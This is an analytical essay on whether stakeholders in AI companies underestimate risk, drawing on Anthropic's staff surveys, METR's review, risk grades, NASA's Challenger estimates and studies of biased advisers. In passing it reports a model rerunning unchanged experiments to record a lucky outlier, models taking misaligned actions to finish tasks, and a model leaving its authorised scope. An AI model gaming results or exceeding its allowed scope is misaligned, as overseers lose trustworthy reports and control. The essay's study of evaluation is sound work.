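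METR doubted that the respondents could judge such things accurately in any case. Its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of the effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated the most it could do.

The question may also have been too narrow. AI progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the research direction. A respondent could then truthfully answer that the model would not replace a researcher, even though the danger the threshold was meant to detect was already present.

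METR graded its objections by severity and rated none of them "critical". It rated the coarse answer options, the doubts about respondents' accuracy and the narrow question "significant", meaning that they left real uncertainty but did not overturn the conclusion. It rated the wording, the sample size and the follow-up "minor".

METR also reviewed summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five respondents, though not the conversations themselves, and found no sign in them that anyone had strongly pressed the respondents to lower their answers. The report's account of the survey generally matched what Anthropic told METR in private. Other private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, made the risk look lower. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but published it without redactions.

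This agreement depended on evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and months of public use without credible accounts of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. Much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. The grade appears to have been right, but one correct answer based on weak evidence does little to show that the same procedure would catch a model that had crossed the threshold.

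### Why asking only some people again changes the count

METR worried that people might feel more pressure to imply a low risk in a conversation than in a questionnaire. Following up only with people whose answers point one way can bias a count even if nobody feels any pressure. For example, suppose that 20% of people change their answer when asked again, whichever answer they gave first, perhaps because they misread the question or thought about it for longer.

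| Who answers again | High answers that stay high | Low answers that become high | Final number of high answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the 5 with high answers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All 16 | 4 | 2.2 | about 6 |

These figures are hypothetical and do not estimate what happened at Anthropic. The selective follow-up lowers the count and the full one raises it, although everyone in the example is equally ready to change their mind in either direction. The difference comes from the 11 people with low answers. If *n* people gave low answers and a fraction *r* of them would have changed, the selective follow-up misses

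*n* × *r* = 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 high answers

Anthropic could have been right about all five and still have missed some people who had underrated the model. The number it missed does not depend on how many of the five changed their answers, or why.

High and low answers were unlikely to change at the same rate, because several of the high answers conflicted with the same person's other answers. If, for example, 80% of high answers and 10% of low ones would change, asking only the five people who gave high answers again would leave one high answer, and asking everyone again would leave about two. Either result supports Anthropic's conclusion, so the selective follow-up probably did little to distort the result here.

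Following up only with people who gave high answers would do more harm in a close case. If eight of 16 people first gave high answers and 20% of answers changed on follow-up, this selective follow-up would leave an average of 6.4 high answers, while following up with everyone would leave eight. Under the old rule, a company could rule out the threshold if fewer than half believed in full automation, so it would rule the threshold out after the selective follow-up but not after the full one.

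Anthropic had a sound reason to question the high answers, since an answer that conflicts with others is more likely to be a mistake. But low answers can be mistaken too. A respondent may have ticked "unlikely" because they had barely used the model or because they pictured a senior researcher's job. One respondent reported a productivity gain of 700%. If that person also ticked "unlikely", the two answers might well be compatible, but they would deserve a follow-up question as much as a high answer from someone who had gained little.

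### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a survey of 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would go down "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6.

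Publishing the first answers was an improvement because it let readers draw their own conclusions. The company's expectation had weaker support. The dialogue about Opus 4.6 had involved only people with high answers, so the number of high answers could not rise. It therefore could not show what would happen if all 18 people clarified their views.

| Model | Respondents | Can already replace an entry-level researcher | Might do so within three months | Reported productivity gain |
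|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 0 | no figure | median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first answers | 16, wider mix of roles | 2 | 3 (likely) | median 100%, mean 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 (50% chance) | about fourfold on average |

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, yet the share of high answers fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. Chance could easily explain this. The 31% figure came from five high answers among 16 respondents, and even if those respondents had been a random sample, the share among all technical staff could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly 14% to 56%. Staff may also have come to expect more of a model before calling it a replacement, or have learned which answers would lead a colleague to call them. Whatever the reason, the share of high answers is a poor measure of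 capability, because it did not rise between two such different models.

The result also mattered less than before because version 3 of the company's policy had replaced the entry-level test with the threshold for automated research, which AI can cross just by doubling the pace of progress. An employee could doubt that Mythos Preview would replace a junior colleague and still believe it was dramatically speeding up the company's research. The card addresses this possibility with another question to staff.

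### Four times as productive

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times, a type of average that a few huge answers affect less. The company wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. But it concluded that overall progress had less than doubled, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

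Under Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.5, the survey could not be used to rule out the threshold if the median gain was threefold or more. The median for Mythos Preview was probably near the geometric mean, so the model would probably have failed that part of the rule. Anthropic had warned when it set the rule that the thresholds would probably change, and it had since adopted a different policy. Still, the old figure would have drawn attention to the answers that most strongly suggested acceleration.

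Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the card for leaving the fourfold figure undefined. On one reading, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours' work in every hour. The post's writer thinks a gain that large is very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the figure on this reading is about 1.55. The writer also believes that informed Anthropic employees would put it nearer 1.5 than 4.

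The post then works out how such a gain would affect AI progress. Let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds up staff, while the computing power for experiments stays the same. The writer attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to training models with more computing power, and assumes that only the algorithmic part benefits:

progress = 2/3 × *s*^0.55 + 1/3

With *s* at 4, progress runs at about 1.75 times its normal pace, close to the doubling that would cross Anthropic's threshold. Progress doubles when *s* is about 5.3, but Anthropic's estimate implies that *s* would have to reach about 40, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe.

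Much of this disagreement stems from the exponent, 0.55, which expresses how strongly research depends on labour. The post treats values from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold gain produces a pace between about 1.3 and 2.1 times normal, so the same survey answer can fall on either side of the threshold. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25 in this formula, slightly below that range. Someone who wanted the threshold to stay uncrossed could favour a low exponent without disputing any survey answer, though someone with no stake might choose the same exponent on the evidence.

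The fourfold figure is not evidence that staff skewed their answers to get the model released. A large gain implies a greater risk of automated research, so anyone trying to make the model look safe would be expected to report a small one. Pride in the model would raise the figure. Anthropic had also decided to offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its skill in cyberattacks, so a reassuring answer about research would not have led to a general release.

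The gap between "four times as productive" and "cannot replace a junior researcher" could also have innocent explanations. A programmer may produce code four times faster with a tool that cannot manage an ambiguous week-long task alone. Respondents may have estimated how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which overstates the benefit if they did some of that work only because AI made it quick. Redwood Research discusses several such meanings of productivity and notes that they have very different implications for progress. It asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and would prefer a third party to run such surveys.

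### What the company relied on instead

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the new threshold mainly because of its experience using the model every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgment based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. The survey had at least produced a count, whereas an outsider cannot check how one officer weighed many conversations. The company admitted that the basis for the judgment was hard to show to others.

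The card describes three failures. In one, the user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written. In another, the model reran unchanged code in most of about 160 experiments to try for a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. A good researcher would do neither. But Anthropic drew the examples from internal reports of problems, so they show how the model fails but not how often.

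Anthropic used its own models in this work. For Opus 4.6, it tried a system in which Claude compared models' performance across the automated tests and looked for faults such as grading errors. For Mythos Preview, Claude searched for examples of failure and summarised them, and people then vetted the results. Claude owns no shares in the company, but staff decide what it should look for. If they ask it to look only for failures and not for successes, the evidence will still be one-sided.

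Anthropic's own index of model capability had started to rise faster. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period. Anthropic argued that the increase did not come from AI speeding up its research. It cited as its most direct evidence interviews with the people behind the advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. It kept the details secret but gave outside reviewers more information.

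Those researchers were best placed to know, but they may also have preferred to credit themselves rather than a tool. That preference would favor the reassuring conclusion even if they didn't care about the release. Redwood Research disputes the company's separate argument that any acceleration before Mythos Preview would count only against the earlier models that helped build it. If weaker models had sped up research, a stronger one would presumably speed it up more.

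Anthropic also investigated early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. The company acknowledged that following up only positive claims introduced some selection bias. Even a fair check would tend to shrink such claims, because those that attract attention are more likely to be overestimates. A balanced check would also examine how much AI had contributed to advances that staff had credited to people.

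### How much a grade can hide

Anthropic usually states its final judgment on each kind of risk as a verbal grade, which can stay the same while the risk changes. Misalignment is the clearest case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the models deployed by summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic again graded the risk from Mythos Preview "very low" but said it was higher than for previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, cites the same grade for another model, Claude Fable 5.

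| Date | What the grade covered | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, as recalled in the card for Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | High-stakes settings, in the second risk report | Low |

Suppose that "very low" meant any probability below 1%. The risk could then rise tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, and still be graded "very low". In the earlier example with a break-even probability of 0.5%, releasing the model is worthwhile at a risk of 0.05% but no better than holding it back at 0.5%. The definition would also allow an executive who wants to release the model to take "very low" to mean 0.05%, and a worried adviser to take it to mean 0.9%.

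The survey's answer options were also too coarse to support the grade. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, whereas METR suggested that a chance below 1% would be closer to "very low". The risk of catastrophe could still be very low if the chance of automation were well above 1%, provided that automation would rarely lead to catastrophe. But Anthropic would then have to argue that it rarely would, and it instead rested its case on the model's inability to automate research.

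The February risk report contained two grades for automated research. Anthropic called the risk "low for the time being" in discussing the model's capabilities, and METR describes the overall argument as one for a "very low" risk of catastrophe. In August, Anthropic graded the risk as low, with less confidence than before. ai.rud.is treats the grade as unchanged, but a reader who remembered "very low" would conclude that the risk had risen.

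The same report, published on 14 August, also contained the higher grade for misalignment. Benzinga reports that Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions recent internal cyber incidents. The company thus raised its estimate when it had evidence that was hard to explain away. This is consistent with the idea that people can reach a preferred conclusion only while they can justify it, but people with no stake who updated honestly would have done the same.

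The card for Opus 5 had appeared only three weeks earlier. It argued mainly that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk had been graded very low, and showed no new worrying tendencies. The card and the risk report need not conflict, because the report covers all of the company's models, including an unreleased one called Model 2. But if Anthropic had underestimated the risk from Fable 5, the comparison would probably have led it to underestimate the risk from Opus 5 as well.

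A low grade can also be wrong because nobody knew an important fact. In April, Anthropic judged that its safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous answers, kept the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low, though not negligible. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers had not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and roughly 133 million exchanges took place on them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and the severity for this category rose in August. People satisfied with a low grade may have had less reason to look for such a gap, but a simple oversight explains it just as well.

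## Whether people with a stake estimate harm differently

Anthropic's surveys cannot be used to compare people with larger and smaller stakes, but such comparisons exist for other hazards. In the most extreme case, the Space Shuttle, engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

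Feynman (1987) described collecting some of the figures at a briefing on the main engines, where he asked three engineers and one manager to write down the chance that the engines would make a flight fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and settled on 1 in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed him. The manager had trained as an engineer, so a lack of technical education does not explain the gap. But four people are too few to generalize from, and the manager may have been repeating an official figure that he had never thought hard about.

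Feynman's report gives a fuller set of estimates for the engines.

| Who estimated | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

This is the order one would expect if having a stake lowered estimates. The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's, and the consultant, who probably had the least to lose, was the most pessimistic. But the manufacturer's engineers may also have known the engine best.

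The Shuttle's later record shows that the managers badly underestimated the risk to the vehicle as a whole. Two of its 135 missions ended with the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, a programme of that length would have two or more losses about 39% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, that would happen in about one in a million programmes. The record doesn't show who was right about the main engines. They caused neither loss, but even at the engineers' figure of 1 in 200, they would have had about an even chance of getting through 135 flights without a failure.

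The managers had reasons for their optimism. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on one earlier flight hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. NASA also stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure and counted only blades that broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

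But ignorance may explain some of the gap. Senior managers told the commission that they had not known about the problems with the seals, and Feynman concluded that information from the engineers was not reaching them. He found no such problem in the Shuttle's flight software, where managers and engineers communicated well and kept to their standards. Those managers presumably depended on the same programme for their jobs and budgets, so a stake does not always produce a gap.

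### Toxicologists and their employers

The NASA estimates came from a handful of people, but *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared larger groups of toxicologists. According to a shorter version of the paper by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology completed the questionnaire, and respondents who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than respondents in universities or government did.

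The clearest difference concerned animal tests. The survey asked whether, given evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. It also asked, without mentioning cancer, whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. *Intuitive Toxicology II* repeated both questions in Canada. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) repeated them in Britain, where 312 of the national society's 857 members replied.

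| Statement and country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, US | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Animals reliably predict human reactions, Canada | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Animals reliably predict human reactions, Britain | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

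Someone who distrusts animal tests in general would reject both statements, so the drop in agreement from one to the other is more informative than either answer alone. Industrial toxicologists started with about as much trust in the tests as the other groups, but their agreement fell the most when a test found cancer, a result that could hurt their employer. In Canada, agreement fell by 26 percentage points among industrial toxicologists and by 12 or 13 points in the other groups. In Britain, it fell by 22 points in industry and 15 in government, and rose slightly in universities.

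That looks like checking unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, but it also has an innocent explanation. Most British toxicologists (85.5%) agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Someone who runs such tests for a living could reasonably trust them in general and still doubt a positive result for cancer. In both Canada and Britain, industry toxicologists had more testing experience.

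The groups also differed in their share of women, who were more likely than men to accept the cancer statement. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of the university respondents but only 22.9% of those in industry. Even if women were 20 points more likely to agree, this would explain only about 3 of the 10 points between universities and industry. Chance is a bigger concern, because a 10-point gap could well arise by luck between groups of about 80 and 115 people. The Canadian groups were even smaller, with between 37 and 60 people in each.

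The gap is in the same direction in all three countries, so it is probably real. Neil and colleagues called it an "affiliation bias". The later papers call it an "affiliation effect" and say that sorting out its causes would take dedicated research. The second name is better, because none of the surveys recorded what the respondents believed before they took their jobs.

### Surveys of AI researchers

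Toxicologists in industry worry less about harm than those in academia, but Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports no such difference among AI researchers in their concern about catastrophe. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Karanam writes that this share was consistent between industry and academia, but gives no separate figures.

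The worry a researcher names doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. One researcher may worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening, and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Another may put that chance at 1% but name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. The result also depends on how the coders categorized answers, since they put another 4.0% in a separate category for alignment and control.

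Such a small share makes differences hard to detect. If 1,000 of the respondents worked in industry, about 34 would have named existential risk, and the true share among industry researchers could plausibly be from 2.3% to 4.5%. "Industry" may also include many people whose pay does not depend on any release decision, such as a bank's machine-learning staff.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking about harm itself. He emailed 1,090 people, and the 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for three of the statements.

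| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were slightly less concerned than academics, as we would expect if having a stake lowers concern, but they were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Neither difference is strong evidence. The published percentages for each career fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean that only 14 worked in industry and eight in safety research. With so few people, a difference of 0.3 points between industry and universities could easily be chance.

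The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large for that. However, most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and people apply for such a fellowship because they already take the risk seriously. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, and he suggests that explaining those ideas better would help. But their lack of concern could also explain their unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it.

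Leaders in AI safety give high estimates of harm. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so whatever effect their work had on their estimates, they still disagreed widely.

A few AI company employees have published their own estimates. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% unless regulation became stronger or the companies slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% on the same condition. Readers who miss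 the condition may overestimate how much risk these employees see overall. For example, someone who puts the risk at 70% without such measures, and thinks there is an even chance of measures that remove the danger, puts the overall risk at 35%.

These statements show that some people who work for AI companies hold high estimates of harm and will say so in public. They are not good evidence of the average estimate among staff, because staff with alarming views had more reason to speak up that week than their colleagues did.

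### Why a gap proves so little

Two groups can give different estimates because different people joined them, because they know different things, or because they have different stakes. If these influences simply add up, then

*D* = *S* + *K* + *M*

where *D* is the difference between the groups' average estimates, *S* is the part due to who chose each job, *K* the part due to knowledge, and *M* the part due to the stake. A survey measures only *D*.

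Suppose company staff and academics both put the risk of a catastrophe at 10%. Staff may have seen unreleased models that would worry anyone, which raises their estimate by 4 points, while owning shares lowers it by 4. *D* is then zero even though the stake has a large effect. If staff instead say 5% and academics 10%, but everyone at the company already believed 5% as a student, *D* is −5 points even though the stake has had no effect.

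Selection continues after people are hired. A safety researcher who comes to think the danger is small may leave for other work, and an engineer who comes to think it is large may resign, as Coxon did. Each departure widens the gap between the two groups' estimates, even if nobody changes an estimate to suit an employer.

If people judge the same evidence differently, that does not by itself show that their motives are the cause. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this argument in 2020 about research on political reasoning. Experimenters had often shown that people on the left and right judge the same information differently, and had attributed this to political motives. But the two sides also start with different beliefs, which can justify scrutinizing the information differently, even for people who care only about accuracy.

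The test from the earlier example, which is faulty 10% of the time and, when faulty, raises an alarm at random half the time, shows how strong this effect can be. After an alarm, an engineer who thinks that 1% of models are dangerous should conclude that there is an 85% chance the test was faulty. A safety researcher who thinks that 20% are dangerous should put that chance at only 22%. The engineer would seem to be dismissing bad news and the researcher to be seizing on it, yet both would be reasoning correctly from their initial estimates. One of those estimates must have been poor, and a stake could have caused that years earlier, but an observer couldn't tell from their reactions to this test.

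### How to isolate the effect of a stake

The cleanest way to test whether a stake changes estimates of harm is to assign the stake at random, as the experiments with the lawsuit and the matched investors did. A company will not hand out shares at random, but it could randomise what reviewers know. Before they read a set of test results, it could tell a random half of them that a launch depends on their grade, and tell the rest only after they have graded. A difference between the two halves' grades would then come from knowing the consequence.

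Another method is to follow the same person through a change of role. In the Challenger investigation, for example, Feynman questioned a Mr Lund of Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets. Lund had changed his mind about the launch after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat". His training and the evidence were the same in both roles. But he may have kept his estimate of the danger and changed only his view of how much danger was acceptable, and he was also under pressure from other people. The comparison would be far more useful if he had written down a probability before and after.

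People at AI companies often change roles in this way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. He wrote then that, without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently. If he gives a much lower estimate in two years, outsiders can ask what he learned in the meantime and whether people who stayed outside learned it too. They would need many such cases, because people choose most of their own moves. Someone who becomes more worried and then resigns has changed role because of the estimate, so the order of events matters.

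A scheduled share sale would be a better test, since it changes what staff own without changing their work. A company could ask the same employees the same question shortly before and after the sale. It would have to compare the answers of everyone who was allowed to sell, including those who kept their shares, because employees who are more worried might be more eager to sell.

Outcomes can also show who was right, as they did for the Shuttle, but this takes a long time when the harm is rare. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 300 releases in a row would pass without one about 5% of the time. An observer would therefore need roughly 300 safe releases to have good grounds for rejecting that figure, and even one catastrophe could be unacceptable. Estimates of smaller harms can be checked sooner. If staff with shares regularly predict fewer security incidents than occur,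 while colleagues without shares predict about the right number, the first group is too optimistic. Some other difference between the groups could still explain this, so checking estimates against outcomes works best in combination with one of the other methods.

### The charge that warnings pay

Many people suspect the opposite bias, that people with a stake exaggerate the harm. Axios reports that Hubinger's statement came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that critics called it either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Leaders of AI companies have given high figures too. Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

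People who give high estimates of AI risk may also have a stake in them. An organisation that studies extinction from AI would lose its donors and its purpose if the risk turned out to be negligible. A chief executive who says that a product could end civilisation also implies that it will be very powerful, which may appeal to investors. Such warnings may lead to strict regulation, which could burden small competitors more than large ones. A company gives up very little by making a high estimate for the coming decade, because the estimate does not block the release of any particular model. The company can therefore warn about the future of AI and still grade its current model as low-risk, and it may profit from both statements.

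Fear of competitors can also make a release seem justified. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that concern about OpenAI and China sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" and helped to justify pushing ahead. Someone who wants to release a model could therefore overestimate the harm from other people's systems while underestimating the harm from their own.

Critics who attribute low estimates of harm to a wish to release the system, and high estimates to a wish to advertise it, can explain any estimate. Suppose 40% of people with shares in an AI company would give a high estimate, and so would 40% of otherwise similar people without shares. A high estimate from a shareholder would then be no evidence that the shares influenced it. The critics need to say in advance which estimates a stake should raise and which it should lower.

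If the argument about distant and immediate risks is right, shareholders should give higher estimates than outsiders with similar knowledge for AI in general, and lower ones for the model their company is about to sell. Neither the London survey nor Field's collected both kinds of estimate, so this prediction remains untested.

Other evidence counts against the simple version of the charge. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the field's founders, also gives a figure of 10% to 20%, and he does not run an AI company. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which seems unlikely to attract prospective shareholders. In his resignation post, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* printed in Croatian, Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words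 carefully in public to sound reasonable and express more fear in private. If so, public statements understate what these people believe, but this is one man's report of private conversations and nobody can check it.

### Acting against one's own interest

Decisions that lose money seem to be better evidence of what people believe than statements, which are easy to make. By limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, Anthropic gave up the sales that a general release would have brought. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests.

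Both decisions show that companies sometimes hold back a model despite a commercial stake in releasing it, but neither was purely a sacrifice. A model that attacks a customer's systems would lead to lawsuits and lost business, so OpenAI may have protected its revenue by waiting, and Anthropic gained publicity from a model it considered too dangerous to sell freely. The evidence of danger was also fairly concrete in each case, and concrete evidence is the hardest to explain away. A company that holds back a model after an alarming test may still underestimate harm when the tests are ambiguous.

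Employees can also act against their own interest, though how much they risk depends on what they ask for. Some have signed a staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Asking every company to slow down together is much less risky for a shareholder than asking one company to stop, because no competitor would gain ground if they all slowed down. Signing still carries some career risk.

Coxon's financial sacrifice was clearer. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, and because employees' shares there vest only after six, he gave up all his equity in the company. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. This counters the charge that he was advertising Anthropic and makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his estimate more accurate, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He also told Mills that he had not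 seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was concerned about what pressure to race would do in future.

He kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV reported that when a Stanford professor asked him why he would not give them up, he replied, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money". The professor suggested that the shares weakened his credibility. They may weaken his moral authority, but their effect on his estimate is less clear. His shares would probably lose value if his warnings led to strict limits on AI companies, which would mean he was speaking against his interest, but they might rise if the warnings convinced investors that OpenAI was close to building something of unlimited power. He has not disclosed how many shares he owns, and there is no sign that he calculated either effect.

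Coxon also said at Stanford that he was not sure he had been right to leave, and that he might go back to an AI company to do safety research. If he does, comparing his estimate from the day before he returns with his estimate a year later would give better evidence than any argument about his shares, though it would still cover only one person, who chose both to leave and to return.

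## Advisers who recommend but do not decide

Many people who estimate harm at an AI company, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, recommend for or against a release but do not make the decision. A stake in the release can distort an adviser's report by changing what she believes, through motivated weighting, or by tempting her to shade the report even though she still believes the true figure.

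Hiding the stake from an adviser until she has judged the evidence may keep it from biasing her belief, but she can still slant her report once she learns what she could gain.

### Learning of a commission before or after the evidence

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and colleagues (2020) studied how a commission affects paid advisers' beliefs by varying when the advisers learned of it. Advisers recommended the option that earned them the commission more often if they learned which one it was before judging the options rather than after. All the advisers knew about the commission by the time they gave advice, so the money alone could not explain the difference.

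Two of the same researchers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), later ran a similar comparison in which the right advice was easy to calculate. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, each adviser recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B's chance was equally likely to be 80% or 40%. The adviser saw one random draw from B, either $2 or nothing. The adviser earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

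If the draw was $0, B had a 75% chance of being the bad version and a 50% chance of paying the client. Recommending B would then cost the client 20 cents on average. If the draw was $2, B's chance of paying was about 67%, so recommending A would cost the client about 13 cents. Clients had little protection against bad advice, since 84% followed the recommendation.

In 213 cases, the commission was for the product that the draw had made the worse choice. Of the advisers in these cases, 79% of those who learned of the commission first recommended that product, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. When the commission and the draw favoured the same product, the order made no detectable difference (89% and 86%). Advisers who saw both on one screen behaved much like those who learned of the commission first, so the protection seems to come from taking in the evidence before learning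 of the stake.

The 62% matters as much as the 17-point gap, because these advisers had seen the draw before they knew what they could earn, and most still recommended the worse product. Confusion explains little of this, since only 11% to 14% of advisers failed to recommend the better product when it also paid them the commission. Many probably knew which product was better and recommended the other for the money. Others may have reinterpreted the draw after learning of the commission, and the experiment cannot separate the two groups.

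Advisers' stated beliefs suggest that some discounted the evidence. When the draw conflicted with their commission, their estimates of B's quality stayed closer to the 50% starting point. They had a reason to be truthful, since an accurate answer earned them another 15 cents. But they stated these beliefs after making their recommendation, so some may have been justifying it.

Advisers who slant their reports only for money have no reason to continue once the money stops, but if the money has changed their beliefs, the bias can last. In *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving*, Chen and Gesche (2017) offered some advisers a bonus for recommending the riskiest of three investments. About half of them recommended it, compared with 4% of advisers without a bonus. After the bonus ended, the advisers who had been offered it were still almost six times as likely as the others to recommend that investment,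 and they chose it more often for themselves. Chen and Gesche attribute this to advisers' wish to see themselves as incorruptible, which makes it awkward to reverse their earlier advice.

An employee who sells her shares in an AI company may likewise keep the harm estimate she formed while she owned them. An adviser's declaration that she has no financial interest is therefore more reassuring if it covers the time when she first judged the evidence.

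### Advisers who choose what to see first

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let advisers choose whether to see the commission or the draw first. Among people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, 55% chose to see the draw first, compared with 45% of a general online sample. To find out whether people cared about the choice, they then charged 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one of the two orders. When the charge was for seeing the commission first, 41% paid it, compared with 30% when it was for seeing the draw first.

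Some of the advisers who paid to see the commission first may have just been curious, but those who wanted to see the draw first seem to have been guarding against their own bias. In a later task, 54.5% of the draw-first group chose not to learn their commission until after they had advised, compared with 31.0% of those who had wanted to see the commission first. When asked why, about half of the professionals who had chosen the draw first said they wanted to limit bias.

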